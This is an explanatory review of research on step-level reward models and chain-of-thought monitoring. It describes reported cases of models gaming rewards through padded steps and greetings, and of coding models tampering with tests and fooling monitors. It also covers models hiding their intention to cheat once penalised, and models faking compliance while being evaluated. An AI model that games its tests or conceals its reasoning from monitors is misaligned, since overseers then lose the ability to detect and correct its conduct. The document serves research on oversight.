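Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, then added the summed step scores from a PRM trained on automatically generated labels. The model scored 24.9% on MATH before training and 30.6% after training with the answer reward alone. With the step scores added, it scored 11.2% after one pass through the data, and later passes lowered the score further.

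In one example, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The model's first steps are empty headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scores 0.98 and 0.97. The model never works anything out. It keeps adding steps until they shrink to single words and an emoji, which still score between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The total reward for this solution was 146.42, in a set-up where a right answer was worth 5.

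The researchers tried two fixes. Their *Clip* rule subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the three steps in the example above would get 0, −0.1 and −0.7, and the padding would get nothing. Their *Delta* rule gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and leaves the last step to the answer reward. The middle scores cancel, so the solution gets only the first step's score, 0.9 in the example, however long it is. With both rules, the model reached 31.4%, just under one percentage point above the result with the answer reward alone. In tests on artificially padded solutions, two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing by length, still favoured some kinds of repetition.

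RL can also fail when the PRM is trained on human labels instead of the automatic labels used in that experiment. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on OpenAI's human labels, and its average score of 57.5 on ProcessBench was the best at the time. When they used the sum of its scores as the reward for RL, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model being trained averaged about 30% over five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before RL.

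One of their training examples shows how this happened. In a nine-step solution, the first three steps set out an approach and the rest carry it out, with mistakes. The PRM reasonably gave the opening steps good scores and the mistaken ones negative scores. But because the scores were added up, the model could earn reward by planning and risked losing it by calculating, so it learned to write the plan and stop.

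Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In the three-step example, each original step would get 0.2 and the padding would get zero. Training now stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, but around training step 270 the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. This happened in every run that used the PRM alone. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or returning an empty response. The PRM scores text from left to right, and it gave these phrases high scores although no solution followed. Using the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a response with one harmless step has no bad step to lower the score.

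Another exploit they list came from the baseline in the RL algorithm. One version of the algorithm subtracted an average score for every step, so solutions with more steps had more subtracted. The model then put its whole solution into one enormous step, and the PRM could no longer check the work piece by piece.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026), from ShanghaiTech University and collaborators, reports the same padding problem with other scorers. The researchers ran RL using two PRMs as the reward, a standard one and a variant that ranks neighbouring steps against each other, both trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. With both, reward climbed quickly while accuracy dropped, and the solutions became long and almost wholly repetitive.

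### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek, some of whose staff had worked on *Math-Shepherd*, tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Outside mathematics, it is hard to define a single step. Checking whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so the developer has to keep retraining it, which takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale RL.

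DeepSeek used programs to check results on mathematics, code and logic problems. It avoided learned scorers of either kind, saying that models exploit them in long training runs. None of these reasons concerns keeping the reasoning readable for a monitor, and DeepSeek did grade R1's reasoning in later stages of training. One reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, and a safety reward model took the entire response as input, including the reasoning. DeepSeek also cautions that its failures don't prove PRMs unworkable.

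### Repairs in 2026

Several fixes tie the step reward more closely to the final answer. The mildest, in *Stop Summation*, gave the training program the correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems and relied on the PRM for the rest. This was enough to keep training stable.

Zhang and colleagues at ShanghaiTech built the link into the reward model itself. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the one that puts the right answer out of reach, given that the solution was still on course before it. The probability that the whole solution stays on course is then the product

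S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and each step earns log(1 − h(t)). The researchers trained the model on final answers as well as on the position of the first wrong step. No step can earn more than zero, so padding has nothing to offer, and in their experiments accuracy kept improving where the older scorers had collapsed. The step rewards add up to log S(T), which is the reward model's own estimate that the answer is right. A solution that fooled this estimate would still be well paid.

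*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to find the first wrong step, rather than using its scores as amounts of reward. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. An attempt with the right answer earns 1 as usual. In a failed attempt, the part before the first error earns 0.5 and the rest earns nothing.

The aim is to make use of the good work in failed attempts. Of 3,000 wrong solutions the researchers sampled, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the solution was sound. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, all 32 attempts from scratch failed, but at least one continuation from the sound opening of a failed attempt succeeded. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model can't learn from an answer check, but it can still learn from a reward for sound openings.

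In the first version of this method, the program recognised steps by labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", and the model began splitting its reasoning into smaller and smaller steps. A long step that contains an error earns no reward, but if the model splits it, most of the pieces count as correct and only the piece with the error goes unrewarded. Liu and colleagues then withheld the reward from the last part of each opening run of correct steps, where the extra pieces tend to gather. This reduced the splitting considerably, but they acknowledge that the method still depends on how the model numbers its steps.

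Other papers from 2026 address the same concern. The central problem in *VeriGate* (2026) is how to add step rewards without losing the reliability of an answer check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves the answer check into the training of the reward model. That model writes an analysis, judges every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is right, but it is rewarded only for the prediction. The method relies on step judgements improving because they help the prediction. DeepMind's ORM had similarly come to agree with human step labels without being trained on any.

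### Do step rewards now beat answer checks?

The four studies that ran both kinds of training had fairly consistent results. The table shows accuracy in percent. Each row uses its own set of benchmarks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study and starting model | Answer check only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 30.6 | – | 31.4 |
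| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues (ShanghaiTech), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.7 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | – | 38.0 |

Simpler methods than these repaired ones still tend to do worse than the answer check alone. For example, Liu and colleagues mixed the average PRM score with the answer check, and the combined reward did worse than the check alone on all three of their models.

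The larger gains look less secure on closer inspection. In *Stop Summation*, most of the increase from 48.3 to 53.3 comes from AMC23, a small test on which the combined method scored 82.5 and each of the others scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods average 45.3, 45.4 and 46.0. The paper also reports each run's best saved checkpoint, so the result for step scores alone comes from before the model stopped solving problems. When the ShanghaiTech group ran the same method without answer checks on different training problems, it scored about a point below the answer check on the five benchmarks, rather than a point above.

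Adding the answer check to the ShanghaiTech group's method lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 43.3 to 33.3. This is odd, because more accurate feedback should not do that much harm, but the test has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to three questions. *Save the Good Prefix* provides firmer evidence, because the researchers averaged 16 attempts per question over eight benchmarks. Their method beat the answer check by 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 points on the three models.

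A carefully built step reward can match an answer check on mathematics, and combining the two works slightly better than the answer check alone. Step scores can also shorten training. In *Stop Summation*, runs that used them reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters, on problems with known answers, whereas DeepSeek's judgement that PRMs weren't worth the extra computation came from much larger runs.

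### Spoiled reasoning and hidden reasoning

All the exploits described so far visibly spoil the reasoning, without any obfuscation. Anyone who read the transcripts would notice the emoji, the plan that stops before the calculation or the birthday greeting. The models had little to conceal in the mathematics problems, since they produced only a solution and had no tools or tests to tamper with.

The four studies tracked accuracy, reward, length and repetition, but none reports a measure of monitorability among its main results. The ShanghaiTech group also counted phrases such as "let's check" per 1,000 tokens and found that they became more common as accuracy improved. That count doesn't measure whether the model really checks anything or whether a reader could predict what it will do.

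Models can also produce wrong steps that look right, which are harder to notice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a PRM rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, the model "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists right answers reached through wrong intermediate logic among reported exploits. Detecting these errors requires people to read the steps, as DeepMind's raters did in 2022. The main results of the newer studies are based on final answers, so they don't show whether the remaining steps became sounder or only better at earning a high PRM score.

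The nearest thing to evasion in these experiments involved a much cruder detector, a program that measures repetition. In one run with doubled step rewards, Cheng and colleagues found that the model began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer check gave them full reward. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then used the program to find these solutions and set their reward to zero. This did not help much, because the model shifted to kinds of repetition that the program missed but a person reading the text would have seen.

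## Penalising the stated intention to cheat: OpenAI's 2025 experiment

Unlike the mathematics problems, a coding task often lets a model pass the tests without doing the work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described an experiment in which they penalised a model for reasoning about such cheating. The advice to avoid putting strong pressure on reasoning is based largely on this experiment, although its results were more mixed than the headlines suggested.

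### What the monitor could see

GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, monitored a reasoning model's work during training. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes some of what it found. When asked to write a complex test function, the reasoning model inserted "return true" after working out that the tests checked only whether the program completed. On another task, it built an empty imitation of the data-analysis library pandas and replaced 19 project files with non-functional copies until every test passed. The plan often appeared openly in the reasoning, in blunt phrases such as "Let's hack". Two kinds of cheating spread to nearly all the training environments, and the researchers had to close the loopholes by hand.

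The monitor flagged 95% of the instances of those two cheats when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. A suspicious edit may just be careless, and a reader has to understand the project to tell. But if the model says in its reasoning that the tests check nothing, the reader knows the edit was deliberate.

Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. The 95% recall is also for two common and fairly crude cheats by a model that had never lost reward for mentioning them.

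### One reward for passing the tests and staying unflagged

In the training experiment, the researchers rewarded a run on a coding task only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor, which in this experiment read only the reasoning. They also trained a baseline model whose reward depended only on the tests. They measured cheating independently of the monitor, because fewer flags could mean that the model cheated less or only that it mentioned cheating less.

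The penalised model cheated less than the baseline and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated often, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. The paper calls this obfuscated reward hacking. A developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had almost stopped.

A simplified calculation shows how one rule can produce both effects. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and cheats in 600 of them. Every cheat passes the tests, and the monitor catches 95% of the cheats and raises no false alarms. Of the 400 honest attempts, one in five passes. A reward for passing the tests goes to 600 cheats and 80 honest solutions. If the reward also requires that the monitor not flag the attempt, it goes to 30 cheats and the same 80 honest solutions.

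Suppose that each round of training makes the model behave like its rewarded attempts, that a cheat which went unmentioned once goes unmentioned again, and that the model gets no better at honest coding.

| | Tests only: attempts that cheat | Tests only: cheats the monitor would flag | Tests and monitor: attempts that cheat | Tests and monitor: cheats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 95% | 60% | 95% |
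| After one round | 88% | 95% | 27% | 0% |
| After two rounds | 97% | 95% | 65% | 0% |

These figures are invented and real training is far more gradual, but the pattern resembles OpenAI's result. At first, the penalty removes most of the cheating. The 30 cheating attempts that escape it are those whose reasoning didn't reveal the intention to cheat, so training on them teaches the model to cheat without stating that intention. After that, the monitor no longer discourages cheating, which increases again because it passes the tests more reliably than honest work.

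If the monitor flags a share q of cheats (its recall), a cheat earns the reward with probability 1 − q. An honest attempt earns it with probability s, the model's chance of solving the task, so honesty has the higher expected reward when s is greater than 1 − q. At 95% recall, the model needs to succeed more than 5% of the time for honesty to be the better choice. At 60% recall, it needs to succeed more than 40% of the time. As recall approaches zero, honesty can at best match the expected reward of cheating.

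*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on toy problems. When the monitor was a simple word filter, small models changed their wording but kept solving the problems in the same way.

A better monitor would slow this process down, but a theorem limits what any monitor can guarantee. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes the result, which is by Skalse and colleagues. Two reward functions are mutually unhackable if improving the expected score on one can never lower the expected score on the other. Over the set of all possible policies, or ways of behaving, this can hold only if at least one of the rewards is constant, and a constant reward can't guide training. So a useful monitor score is not guaranteed, in general, to keep agreeing with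 what the developer wants under unlimited optimisation. As Jarmak points out, the theorem doesn't estimate how much optimisation it takes to expose a disagreement, and a real model with limited training may never reach one.

### Discarding flagged attempts instead

A developer can also use the monitor without training against it. The model trains on the tests alone, and when it later works on a task, the developer discards any attempt that the monitor flags and asks for another. Baker and colleagues compared the penalised model with this procedure, allowing up to 32 attempts per task. One approach did better earlier in training, and the other did better later.

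If a share h of attempts cheat and the monitor flags a share q of those, the share of cheats among the attempts that get through is

h(1 − q) / (1 − hq)

When 60% of attempts involve cheating, filtering with a monitor that has 95% recall lowers the share to 7% of the attempts that pass, while a monitor with 60% recall lowers it only to 37.5%. The filter works much less well once nearly every attempt involves cheating. In the "tests only" column above, cheating reaches 97% after two rounds, and 65% of the attempts that pass the filter then involve cheating.

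That is the same 65% that the penalised model reached, because under the simplified assumptions the final mix is the same whether the monitor removes flagged cheats during training or afterwards. In real training, each approach has an advantage. A penalised model gets a larger share of its reward from honest solutions, which may teach it to code better. An unpenalised model keeps stating its plans, so the developer can still find out how much it cheats and improve the filter.

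Filtering also takes more computation. When 97% of attempts involve cheating, the developer in the example would need about 13 tries on average to get one that passes the monitor, and on 8% of tasks all 32 attempts would fail.

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep reasoning readable. A developer who does not penalise the reasoning forgoes any improvement the penalty would have brought, and may also have to pay for the extra attempts. Unlike the negative alignment tax that OpenAI reported in 2023, this tax is a real loss, because the penalty did improve performance for a while.

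Whether the monitorability tax is worth accepting depends on what else the developer can measure. OpenAI's researchers could count cheats independently of the monitor because they already knew which cheats to look for. A developer who knows the cheats may be able to simply fix the tests. The monitor is most valuable for cheats that nobody has thought of yet, but the developer has no independent count of those to show whether the monitor's recall has collapsed.

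### How far the result reaches

The cheats were too simple to need a written plan, so the experiment doesn't show that a penalty would hide a scheme that takes pages of reasoning to devise.

The monitor in the training run also checked only the model's reasoning, so code that cheated went unpenalised as long as the reasoning looked clean. The penalised model was not a frontier model. A more capable one might learn to conceal its plans sooner, but it would also solve more tasks honestly and so have less to gain from cheating. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

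OpenAI's set-up was closed, so outside researchers had to build their own. None of their experiments reproduces the original exactly, and most use models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

### The closest replication

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, came nearest, though they studied deception rather than cheating on coding tasks. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, with a reward for helpfulness alone, which conflicted with its earlier training to be harmless as well. In the prompts, they told the model whether it was being evaluated before deployment or was already deployed. The researchers then measured the share of chains of thought in which the model planned to fake compliance during evaluation, and the gap between its behaviour under evaluation and in deployment, as scored by a reward model.

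With a reward based only on the model's answers, both measures rose during training. When the researchers added a penalty from a second model that read the reasoning, deceptive reasoning fell sharply, but the gap in behaviour kept widening. OpenAI found the same combination with a different model, task and monitor.

In a third run, Ji and colleagues had the model write a short assessment of its own reasoning before answering, and they used that assessment to set the penalty. Deceptive reasoning fell and the gap stayed smaller, so concealment did not appear. To stop the model from writing itself favourable assessments, they used a separate copy for the assessment and updated it every 15 steps.

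The third run is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it changed several things at once. The monitor wrote its assessment as part of the same text, was trained differently from the outside judge and was refreshed during training. The run lasted only 150 steps. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes the model can diagnose itself accurately, and that it may not work in adversarial settings.

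### Would it help to penalise the cheating itself?

If training penalises only the mention of cheating, a natural remedy is to have the monitor read the code. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model that they trained without chain of thought. On coding problems, the model could earn full reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged an answer, and they ran every condition ten times.

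They tried two kinds of monitor: a much larger language model that judged the answer, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With a simple penalty based on either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating. The model found answers that the monitor misjudged and learned to produce more of them. Training can therefore teach a model to evade a monitor that reads finished code, as well as one that reads its reasoning.

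The most useful comparison was with simulated monitors, which the researchers made by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These monitors suppressed cheating and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% accurate monitor, a cheat earned a reward of 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Because the errors followed no pattern, the model couldn't exploit them to change these averages.

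A monitor's accuracy before training, such as the 95% recall OpenAI measured, is thus a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward. That depends on whether its errors have something in common that the model can learn, as the 5% of cheats that OpenAI's monitor missed presumably did.

Some of the design changes helped. Including easier problems reduced cheating with and without a monitor, as expected from the threshold above, because honest work succeeds more often on easy problems. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but had a greater risk of teaching evasion. Wong and colleagues also applied these lessons to answering medical questions and writing biographies, where some of their redesigned interventions brought cheating back down to its level before training.

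### A quiet monitor and widespread cheating

The same penalty can succeed in one run and fail in another even when the monitor's output is the same in both. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming problems. They showed the model one test, hid others, and counted an answer as a cheat if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

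Two of the monitors measured how early the model settled on its answer. They cut the reasoning short, had the model answer from the fragment, and checked how often that answer matched its final one. One monitor cut the reasoning at five points and the other at one. The usual cheat was to write in the expected output of the visible test, which requires no reasoning, so a model that settled very early was suspect. A third monitor was a probe. For each monitor, the table gives the share of answers that cheated at the end of training in three runs that differed only in random seed.

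| Penalty from | Lowest run | Middle run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-answer monitor, five cuts | 15.6% | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| Early-answer monitor, one cut | 9.4% | 13.3% | 93.0% |
| Probe | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.9% |

A single run without any penalty ended at 98.4%. In all six runs with an early-answer monitor, the median suspicion score was zero, whether the model cheated on one answer in ten or nine in ten. Among the runs with one cut, the run that cheated most had the lowest average suspicion score.

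The probe failed for a more mundane reason. The researchers had validated it at the end of the model's code, but during training they applied it at a later position, where its score was practically zero from the first recorded step. The model therefore had almost no penalty to evade.

Three runs for each monitor are too few to show which penalty is better, and these monitors measure something quite different from a stated plan. The table does show that a low score proves little once the score is part of the reward. Zhou and Tao conclude that a developer needs a separate check on behaviour, such as their hidden tests. Jarmak makes a related recommendation for coding agents in general, and says that the independence of such a check depends on who controls it. Two strongly correlated measures can still be useful together, as long as whoever is seeking approval can't alter the second one.

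### Penalties that were not evaded

In other experiments, the cheating did stop. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a penalty based on a monitor of the model's internal states. Late in an extended training run, the model cheated 0.0% of the time and solved 21.3% of the problems honestly. With a penalty based on the model's self-reports, it cheated 50.9% of the time and solved 12.5% honestly. But at half the penalty weight, the internal-state monitor did worse than the self-reports.

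In the same work, a model learned to evade a monitor that relied on word frequencies. At first the monitor separated cheats from honest answers very well, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. By step 240 of training against it, its score had dropped to 0.14, which means it ranked most cheats as less suspicious than honest work. By then, 46% of the answers that passed the tests in training were cheats. The internal-state monitor, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96% of them. Keeping a monitor out of the reward preserved its accuracy, which is consistent with OpenAI's advice.

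Other training settings also affect the outcome. Zhou and Tao adapted their programming problems from work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who varied both the size of the penalty and the strength of the term that keeps a model close to its starting point. Honest behaviour appeared when both were high enough. Cheating and evasion were common when the term was weak, as it was throughout Zhou and Tao's experiments.

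These successes came from monitoring internal states or answers, not from penalising stated intentions. The evidence is less favourable for penalising what an outside reader finds in the reasoning. In both OpenAI's experiment and Ji and colleagues' replication, the incriminating text disappeared faster than the behaviour. Those are only two set-ups, and neither tested whether strongly constraining the model to stay close to the original would have prevented this.

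### An unpenalised model may not confess either

The case for leaving reasoning ungraded also assumes that a model under no such penalty will go on stating its plans, as OpenAI's baseline did. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions, and put no penalty on the reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model got the reward only if its answer exceeded that limit. In another, the prompt asked the model to compare two equally good responses fairly, but the model earned more by favouring responses from one company's model. In the third, the prompt asked for correct code, but the model got the reward only if its code passed some of the tests and failed others.

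By the end of training, the models did what the reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. On the word-limit task, the models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the number of words allowed.

These tasks are artificial, which probably matters. A coding model that skips the tests has found the loophole itself, and it may have to think about the tests to do so. A model that learns to write long answers, or to favour one company, can pick up the habit gradually without ever forming a plan to put into words. Given the 18%, OpenAI's 95% still stands but seems to apply only to the kind of cheating that a model tends to think through in writing.

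## How reasoning changes when only the final answer is graded

Yan and Hewitt did not penalize their models' reasoning, but it was still of little use to a monitor. Leaving reasoning ungraded removes the most direct pressure on it, but training can still reshape it through changes to the answers, penalties on everything the model writes, and the text the developer starts from.

### How a grade on the answer reaches the reasoning

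The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so an update aimed at one usually moves the other. Suppose training takes a small step of size η on an answer y with reward R(y). The log-probability of some other piece of reasoning z′, written for another problem x′, changes by about

η × R(y) × [∇log p(y | x, z) · ∇log p(z′ | x′)]

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients component by component and adding up the results. The change is zero only if the two directions are at right angles, which is unlikely when the answer and the reasoning discuss the same subject in the same words. If a developer gives negative rewards to answers that mention a shortcut, talk of shortcuts will tend to become rarer in the reasoning too. Reasoning models do write differently in the two places, which should limit the spillover. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to have a separate model tidy the reasoning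 for users avoids it, because the training for presentability then falls on different weights.

The second route would exist even if the weights were separate. A model reads its own reasoning before it answers, so a plan stated in the reasoning tends to appear in the answer. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in every attempt and states it in the reasoning half the time. It admits the shortcut in 60% of the answers that follow open reasoning, and in 20% of the others. A grader who sees only answers rewards the ones without an admission, which are 40% of the attempts with open reasoning and 80% of the rest. If the model imitates its rewarded attempts, each round halves the odds of open reasoning, and its share falls from 50% to 33%, then 20%, then 11%, even though the grader never sees the reasoning. The model still takes the shortcut in every attempt.

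These figures are invented, but the condition they illustrate is general. Answer-only rewards put pressure on the reasoning whenever honest reasoning makes the answer more likely to contain something the grader marks down. A program that checks whether a sum equals 3 marks down nothing of this kind, but a human or a model that rates how good an answer sounds probably marks down many such things.

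### Charges on everything the model writes

Many developers also want shorter reasoning, because every token takes time and money. The simplest way to get it is to subtract a penalty c for each of the L tokens in a response, so the reward becomes R(y) − cL. If c is 0.0001 and a right answer is worth 1, a 40-token sentence has to raise the chance of success by more than 0.4 percentage points to increase the expected reward. A sentence that works out an intermediate result can easily do that, but one that announces a decision the model would have made anyway cannot. Such announcements exposed many of the cheats in OpenAI's experiment.

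A less obvious charge comes from the term that keeps a model close to its starting point, usually called the KL penalty. Its purpose is to stop the model from drifting into gibberish or losing other skills. The developer subtracts β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, and in the usual set-up the divergence covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The behaviour that maximises the combined objective has a simple form:

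p*(z, y | x) ∝ p₀(z, y | x) × exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. Two attempts that earn the same reward have the same exponential factor, so training leaves their relative frequency exactly where the original model had it.

Suppose the original model plans in writing to overwrite a test in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and carries out 90% of those plans. In the other attempts its reasoning looks ordinary, but it still overwrites the test in 1 of every 1,000. Both kinds of cheat pass the tests and earn the same reward. After training, about 92% of the cheats would come with ordinary-looking reasoning, even though the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains. If the original model cheated without a written plan in only 1 of every 100,000 attempts, 90% of the cheats would instead come with a stated plan. The KL penalty therefore does the most harm when the cheat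 is simple enough to carry out without written steps.

The same formula helps explain why Taufeeque and colleagues saw honest behaviour when the KL penalty was strong. At β = 1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of cheating by only 2.7, so a rare cheat stays rare. At β = 0.02 it multiplies them by e⁵⁰, so the model cheats almost every time on a problem it cannot solve honestly. A weak KL penalty may therefore be worse than either a strong one or none, because it is too small to prevent the cheat but still favours reasoning that looks like the original model's. Applying the penalty to the answer alone removes the direct pull on the reasoning, but can still affect it indirectly because the same weights produce both.

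### Text inherited from earlier models

Developers often begin RL with a model that has already learned to imitate written reasoning from an older model. Imitation training teaches the model to reproduce every token of that reasoning, so the effects of whatever shaped the older model's reasoning carry over. If the developer kept only transcripts whose answers a judge liked, the judge's preferences carry over too.

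"Ungraded" may describe only the latest stage of a model's training. DeepSeek's small distilled models learned to reason from text written by R1, which DeepSeek had rewarded for keeping its reasoning in one language. A researcher who trains one of these models further and grades only its final answers therefore starts with reasoning that somebody has already selected. Developers have also sometimes graded reasoning by accident, and the effects can carry over into later training in the same way.

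### A score for what the monitor can tell

Answer-only training could damage reasoning in these ways, but whether it does has to be measured. The most widely used measure is g-mean², which Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It multiplies the monitor's true positive rate (the share of real cases it catches) by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it clears). The name reflects that this product is the square of the two rates' geometric mean.

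A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. One that flags at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.81.

An experimenter can add a hint to the prompt and see whether the answer changes, which produces both cases where the hint had an effect and cases where it didn't. The monitor then judges from the reasoning which kind each case is. Some apparent effects are noise, because a model's answers vary by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their datasets, the code for the metric and a new filtering method that makes estimates less sensitive to this noise.

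### Early gains that mostly stall

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked this score during ordinary RL on two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and in the required format. They trained copies of each model for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science or instruction-following problems, and on mixtures of these. A separate 32-billion-parameter model served as the monitor.

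Earlier work, including that of Guan and colleagues, reported that monitorability often rises early in such training as a "free gift", meaning that the training did not aim for it. The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and three kinds of test.

| Training data | Gain by the best point in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
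| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column somewhat overstates the gains from training, because it takes the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps and so includes lucky fluctuations along with real gains. Even so, the averages don't show the steady decay that the indirect routes might suggest. Some losses don't show in the averages, however. After training on science problems, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science and considerably less so on code and on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

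Instruction-following data helped most consistently. The two models reached their highest scores, 0.64 and 0.57, when the researchers trained them for 600 steps on all the other data and then for another 600 on instruction following. A monitor that was right 80% of the time on both kinds of case would score 0.64, which is a large improvement but not enough to rely on alone.

The models got better at most tasks during training, but their monitorability did not always improve with performance. The correlation between the two was positive in some domains and negative in others, and this pattern differed between the two models.

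### What the score may be rewarding

Xiong and colleagues' explanation for the gains is less reassuring than the gains. Monitorability tended to rise as the model's responses became less varied. RL narrows a model to the lines of reasoning that work, and a few regular patterns may be easier for a monitor to read. The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when producing new ones. The more monitorable checkpoints gave more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but their answers tended to give less attention to the reasoning.

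Tests built on hints can be misleading because the hints are in the prompt. A model that attends closely to the prompt may mention the hint in its reasoning and also use it in its answer, even if the reasoning doesn't influence the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability" in such cases.

To check, they edited the end of the reasoning, for example by swapping its conclusion, and tested whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on the hint test mostly did well on this one too. Results on the two tests matched less consistently for the smaller model, especially on general-knowledge questions. The gains therefore look fairly reliable for Qwen3-4B and less so for the smaller model.

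In two further experiments with the smaller model on mathematics problems, the researchers capped the length of responses during training. The model averaged 0.36 with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a cap of 8,192, although it solved slightly more problems with the higher cap. So pressure towards brevity doesn't always make reasoning less informative. However, a cap works differently from a penalty per token, because a response already under the cap gains nothing by being shorter.

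The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. Training on easy problems gave an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for hard ones. On the mathematics tests, the model trained on hard problems scored only 0.06, well below what coin tosses would score, which can happen when a monitor clears nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model solved too few of the hard problems to develop consistent habits.

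Harder test questions also lowered the scores. A hint changes the task, because a model that can't work out the answer can still copy it from the hint without writing any steps. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily contradict the argument that difficult tasks force a model to write its reasoning down.

### The two proxies in OpenAI's November 2026 study

We may learn little about frontier training from small models trained for a few hundred steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) covers far larger models, but it measures monitorability indirectly, through how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can alter its reasoning when instructed to, which is called controllability. The researchers found that both RL and training on model-generated data can raise controllability. They call both proxies imperfect,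 but conclude that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The first proxy tracks whether a model needs its written working memory, and pretraining alone can shift it. OpenAI found that models do better without written reasoning when the base model (the model before any RL) has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Developers try to lower perplexity because that generally means a more capable model, so general progress can lead to a loss of readable reasoning before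 anyone has chosen a reward.

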